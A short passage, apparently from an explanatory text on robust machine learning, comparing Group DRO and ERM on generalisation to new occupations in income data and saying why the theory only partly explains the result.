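The theory covers new occupations only if they are combinations of the old ones, so it only partly explains the success on the income data. Group DRO's success there also went beyond its guarantee. When Wu and colleagues chose models by performance on the worst training occupation instead of average performance, Group DRO's error on new occupations fell to 0.449, while ERM's stayed at 0.487. The new occupations may have been easier to handle than a new hospital or camera because average incomes were similar across occupations.
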